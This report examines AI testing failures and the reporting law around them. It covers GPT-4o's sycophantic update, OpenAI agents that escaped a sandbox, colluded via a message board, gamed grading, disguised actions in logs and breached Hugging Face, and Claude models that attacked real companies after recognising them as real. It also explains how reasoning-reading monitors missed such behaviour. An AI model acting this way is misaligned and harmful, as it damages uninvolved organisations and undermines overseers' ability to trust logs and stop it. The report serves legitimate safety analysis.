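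OpenAI finished rolling out its GPT‑4o update on 25 April. By 27 April, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the model's sycophancy clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Since staff needed about two days of wide use to see the problem, a slower rollout would probably have exposed far fewer people to it.

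The A/B test failed even though it sampled real users in ordinary use, so its conditions were close to those in the field. It measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like replies that agree with them. If 60% of sound updates and 80% of sycophantic ones win such a test, a sycophantic update is 1.33 times as likely to win as a sound one. On those figures, the win that reassured OpenAI should have made it slightly more worried about sycophancy. Adding users would have measured approval more precisely, but approval was the wrong thing to measure.

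The update also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and the A/B test then counted the same kind of ratings. The test was therefore partly measuring what the model had been trained to improve. OpenAI's early view was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately could not have shown this combined effect.

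The testers were right this time, but OpenAI's review doesn't count the updates that felt wrong to them and turned out well, so it's unclear how many good updates the company would delay by always following such doubts. OpenAI decided to accept some of these delays. It said that behaviour problems could now block a release even when the figures looked good, added tests for sycophancy, and planned a trial phase for volunteers. The review also gives no rate of sycophantic replies before or after the update, but its account of the decision is still credible because it reflects badly on the company.

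### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (models that run commands and work through long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test at OpenAI. The test harmed a company that had no part in it, although early tests are supposed to be safe.

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it left out the safeguards that protect its products and relied on a sandbox, a set of isolated computers without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company had tested and validated this sandbox. That earlier check wrongly predicted that the sandbox would hold.

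It had already failed several times on a smaller scale, according to the technical report that OpenAI published the same day.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know of the message board's existence |
| 27 June | A security monitor flagged unusual activity on the research network, and staff traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
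| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded a shared software service, and staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline and blocked the known weaknesses, then resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitor flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and linked them to the breach the next day |

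Each warning could be read as harmless or as a narrow problem, as the early torpedo failures could. After 5 July, staff repaired the weakness they had found and treated the repair as enough. The agents found another within about a day of the restart. Fixing one route gave little indication of whether the agents would find the next, because they were still searching as persistently as before.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied the agents' conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents gained control of parts of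 the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July and copied a limited amount of private data.

Because the agents could message each other, one escape from the sandbox could lead to many more. Suppose, for example, that each agent has one chance in 10,000 of finding a way out. Among 10,000 isolated agents, testers should expect about one escape. If an agent that escapes can tell 1,000 others how it got out, they should expect several hundred. A sandbox test that tries agents one at a time measures the chance that an agent escapes on its own, but not the effect of sharing. The agents' failures were not independent, just as the computers in the CrowdStrike outage did not fail independently, because they all loaded the same file.

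OpenAI also found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join in, and some of those budgets far exceeded what OpenAI's products allow. The test relied heavily on conditions that are probably rare in ordinary use, so the share of agents that misbehaved is a poor estimate of how often a customer's agent would.

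OpenAI makes a similar argument. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the agents' tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with a product's software and instructions. This supports the view that the missing safeguards mattered. But a product runs far more often than a test. If the rate is 100 times lower and people start 1,000 times as many sessions under the same conditions, there will be ten times as many incidents.

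The test also measured the intended skill poorly. Many agents had worked out the correct flags by cheating days before they attacked Hugging Face. They kept going because they had read ExploitGym's public description and concluded that the marking would also check how they had found the flags. OpenAI's version did not, so flags obtained by cheating would have passed, and the attack gained the agents no extra marks.

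### What the two reports could establish

Wijk and colleagues had better records than anyone had of the Patriot. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They traced 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them and concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the board's activity between 7 and 13 July.

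On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion, so they could not tell how many agents had read the board and declined to join. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board, and the investigators revised and expanded their report. They found that over 90% of the 533 agents active during the main attack had quickly joined it, though a few wrote that it was unethical and refused.

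Their brief was narrow, however. They worked at OpenAI for six days, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from what they published. They say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, but their report gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July, with most of the work on the last week. Either way, their task excluded the warnings in May, the training that produced the behaviour, and OpenAI's handling of the alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) took its account of the missed warnings from OpenAI's own report.

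The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the investigators analysed them with agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The investigators caught several errors in that analysis, expected that others remained, and could not rule out that the model had misled them.

The two reports agree on the main events but differ on the agents' motives. OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary cause. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marking worked, since many already had their answers. OpenAI also mentions that motive, so the difference is partly one of emphasis, but it affects the remedy because hiding the answers would do little to stop an agent that is looking for the marking scheme.

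The second difference concerns the records. OpenAI says it observed agents trying to falsify their actions, but that none of these attempts changed the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents deliberately disguised actions in more than 7% of their transcripts. They found only small, obvious attempts but cannot rule out better ones. The two statements may refer to different logs. If they refer to the same logs, one is wrong, and future investigators could not trust an agent's log as they would a flight recorder.

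Hugging Face independently detected and announced the intrusion and, as Fortune (2026) reported, published its own technical account. When OpenAI sent it credentials found among the agents' files, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. Its investigation also turned up the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. These matches leave little doubt about who was responsible.

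OpenAI has also said that its current monitoring, in which one model reads another's reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved the monitors with hindsight after the breach, so it may have tested them on the same data it used to improve them. At the time of the breach, OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and most internal coding, but had not switched them on for these tests.

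OpenAI has since required this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks and restarted its largest run on 28 August. It also ran alignment tests on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, before staff could use it, and the results could have blocked internal use.

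### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. In six of them, a Claude model gained access to a real organisation's systems, and three organisations were affected in total.

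All six runs used exercises from an outside partner, Irregular. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. The earliest run took place in April, and neither company noticed the open connection until July. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the breaches. Rep. Casar's office argued in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers to Congress suggested its own systems would ever have caught them.

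| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target | It recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 real systems installed, then used what it obtained to enter a security company's systems | Its reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation |
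| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In July, Anthropic called these events closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It was cautiously optimistic because the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped unprompted. Both readings have since weakened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a follow-up published on 31 August, names two faults in the models themselves: motivated reasoning, which means reading the evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow goal.

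In a later, longer assessment, Anthropic researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the original transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence the models saw. The research model continued its attack in most of these repeats, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. A single stop is weak evidence that a model will always stop, since it is only 3.3 times as likely from such a model as from one that stops in 30% of runs. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, it admitted more often that it might do harm but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

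The assessment also added a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so the partner's tests had been going wrong for longer than Anthropic first reported. Anthropic had missed the incident because its first search left out a set of transcripts, much as engineers had missed the cracked welds of 1989. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had a model review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incidents as severe.

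Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a pre-release test of 1,000 runs with the same mix would have had about a 4% chance of including one. That rate combines how often the set-up was faulty with how models behave when it is. Anthropic's later experiments separated the two by giving models a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, Claude Opus 5 did so 31% of the time and Claude Mythos 5.1 33%. The behaviour was common under these conditions, and a small test that created them would have found it.

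Anthropic says that its audits before release gave no warning of misconduct this serious, and that it had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. That condition therefore had a test share of zero in the gap formula. The company had described milder forms of both faults in earlier published safety reports, so its tests had revealed the kind of failure but not how severe it could become.

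The new figures are hard to interpret because models can recognize a simulation. In the real incidents, models did damage while writing that they were in a test, whereas testers usually worry that a model will behave well because it suspects one. In every simulated run with severe harm, the model also stated, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. A newer model's lower rate could therefore mean that it behaves better or that it found the simulation more convincing. Anthropic also warns that the rates are inflated because the model running the exercise was trying to provoke misconduct.

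The simulations don't rank the models reliably. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs but had one of the lower rates in the simulated exercise, at 22%. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but in its own results, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher rate, at 70% against 59%.

The misconfiguration cannot be the whole explanation. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in one of its tests, where the testers had deliberately given it access.

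Anthropic's check of its monitors was less reassuring than OpenAI's. One system, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It flagged about half when the model's written reasoning was removed, apparently because the reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Monitors that read reasoning are central to OpenAI's new safeguards, and this result is a good reason to pair them with one that sees only the actions. Anthropic says its newer monitors, which block an action before it happens, reliably catch this behaviour.

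Anthropic paused its security tests, then resumed them under new rules that also bind outside partners. Under these rules, partners should check before a test that the sandbox is sealed and that each task can be solved. Prompts should state which systems are off limits as an instruction ("you should not access the internet") instead of a claim about the surroundings. A monitor should watch each run and stop it if the model leaves the permitted area. These rules address the conditions the incidents had in common, but they also make the tests less like a real attack, in which nobody guarantees a solution.

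### The model that OpenAI held back

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that in September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's agents had failed in the same general way in July, so the company had good reason to take the result seriously.

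Nobody can check whether the forecast for GPT-6.1 Astra was right, because the model has no ordinary users and so has no field rate to compare with the test rate. A forecast for GPT-5.4 could be checked because people used that model. If OpenAI releases a later version after more training, its field record will describe a different model.

Models that fail a test are not released, so it is hard to learn how often tests raise false alarms. Suppose one set of tests stops ten models, six of which would have done serious harm, and a worse set stops ten models, only three of which would have. Both leave the same public record of ten models that nobody used. Developers can find out that a test wrongly passed a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but they never see most of the cases where a test wrongly stopped one. Drug companies have the same problem with compounds they drop after phase 2.

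Developers can get some indirect evidence of how a model that failed testing would have performed in the field. A model that barely fails should behave much like one that barely passes, so developers can estimate its performance from the field records of models that barely passed. They could also run the shelved model on recorded conversations, which would test it on realistic requests but wouldn't show how users would have responded. With so few models near the pass mark, either method would give only a rough idea. A developer deciding on a single model may reasonably accept that uncertainty, because releasing a bad model could do much more harm than a delay.

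### Who held the records

| Event | Records | Outside access | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Test results, user ratings, staff opinions | None reported | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Full transcripts with reasoning, the message board, Hugging Face's own records | Three investigators for six days, on agreed questions | OpenAI, with Wijk and colleagues on the agents' conduct and Hugging Face on its own systems |
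| Anthropic's incidents | Transcripts of every run, and repeats from chosen points | An agreement with METR for eight weeks, which can be extended | Anthropic, before METR's findings |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | None reported | OpenAI |

The Hugging Face case has the best evidence about what happened, because the attacker's records and the victim's agree. The best evidence about cause comes from the Anthropic case, where the company's researchers could replay the events with one detail changed, as investigators did with the 787's battery. No one outside Anthropic has repeated those experiments yet, although the company has published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to analyse.

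In the cases with both an early and a late account, the early one found less fault with the model. Anthropic first blamed an operational failure, then within about a month identified two faults in its models. Its explanation changed partly because it had wanted to disclose quickly, and it now says that it should not have made strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. An outside team could still have caught the mistake sooner. The Decoder reports that METR wants such teams to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. That could take weeks or months. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closer to this kind of investigation than the August work at OpenAI did, because it covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees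 share confidential information.

### What the law requires

These companies published their reports voluntarily. Legal duties to report are narrower, and most cover harm to people or property better than they cover a test that goes wrong.

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. They must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

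Most of the act's definition concerns deaths, injuries or a catastrophe. One part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July intrusion injured nobody. Whether it met the deception part would depend on how one interprets the agents' attempts to disguise their actions, and the two August reports differ on this.

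Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. The act generally does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI's research model was never meant for release, so the duty may not apply to it. It is harder to say whether the duty covers GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release.

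The EU AI Act treats AI systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring or medical devices, as high-risk. Their providers will have to monitor them after sale and normally report serious incidents within 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An amendment that took effect in July changed the starting dates for high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

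New York's RAISE Act will shorten the deadline for reporting a safety incident to 72 hours. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A 72-hour limit would have suited the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI went public a day after making the connection. It would not have sped up Anthropic's first disclosure, because the 72 hours start only when a developer knows that something has happened, and Anthropic did not look until late July.
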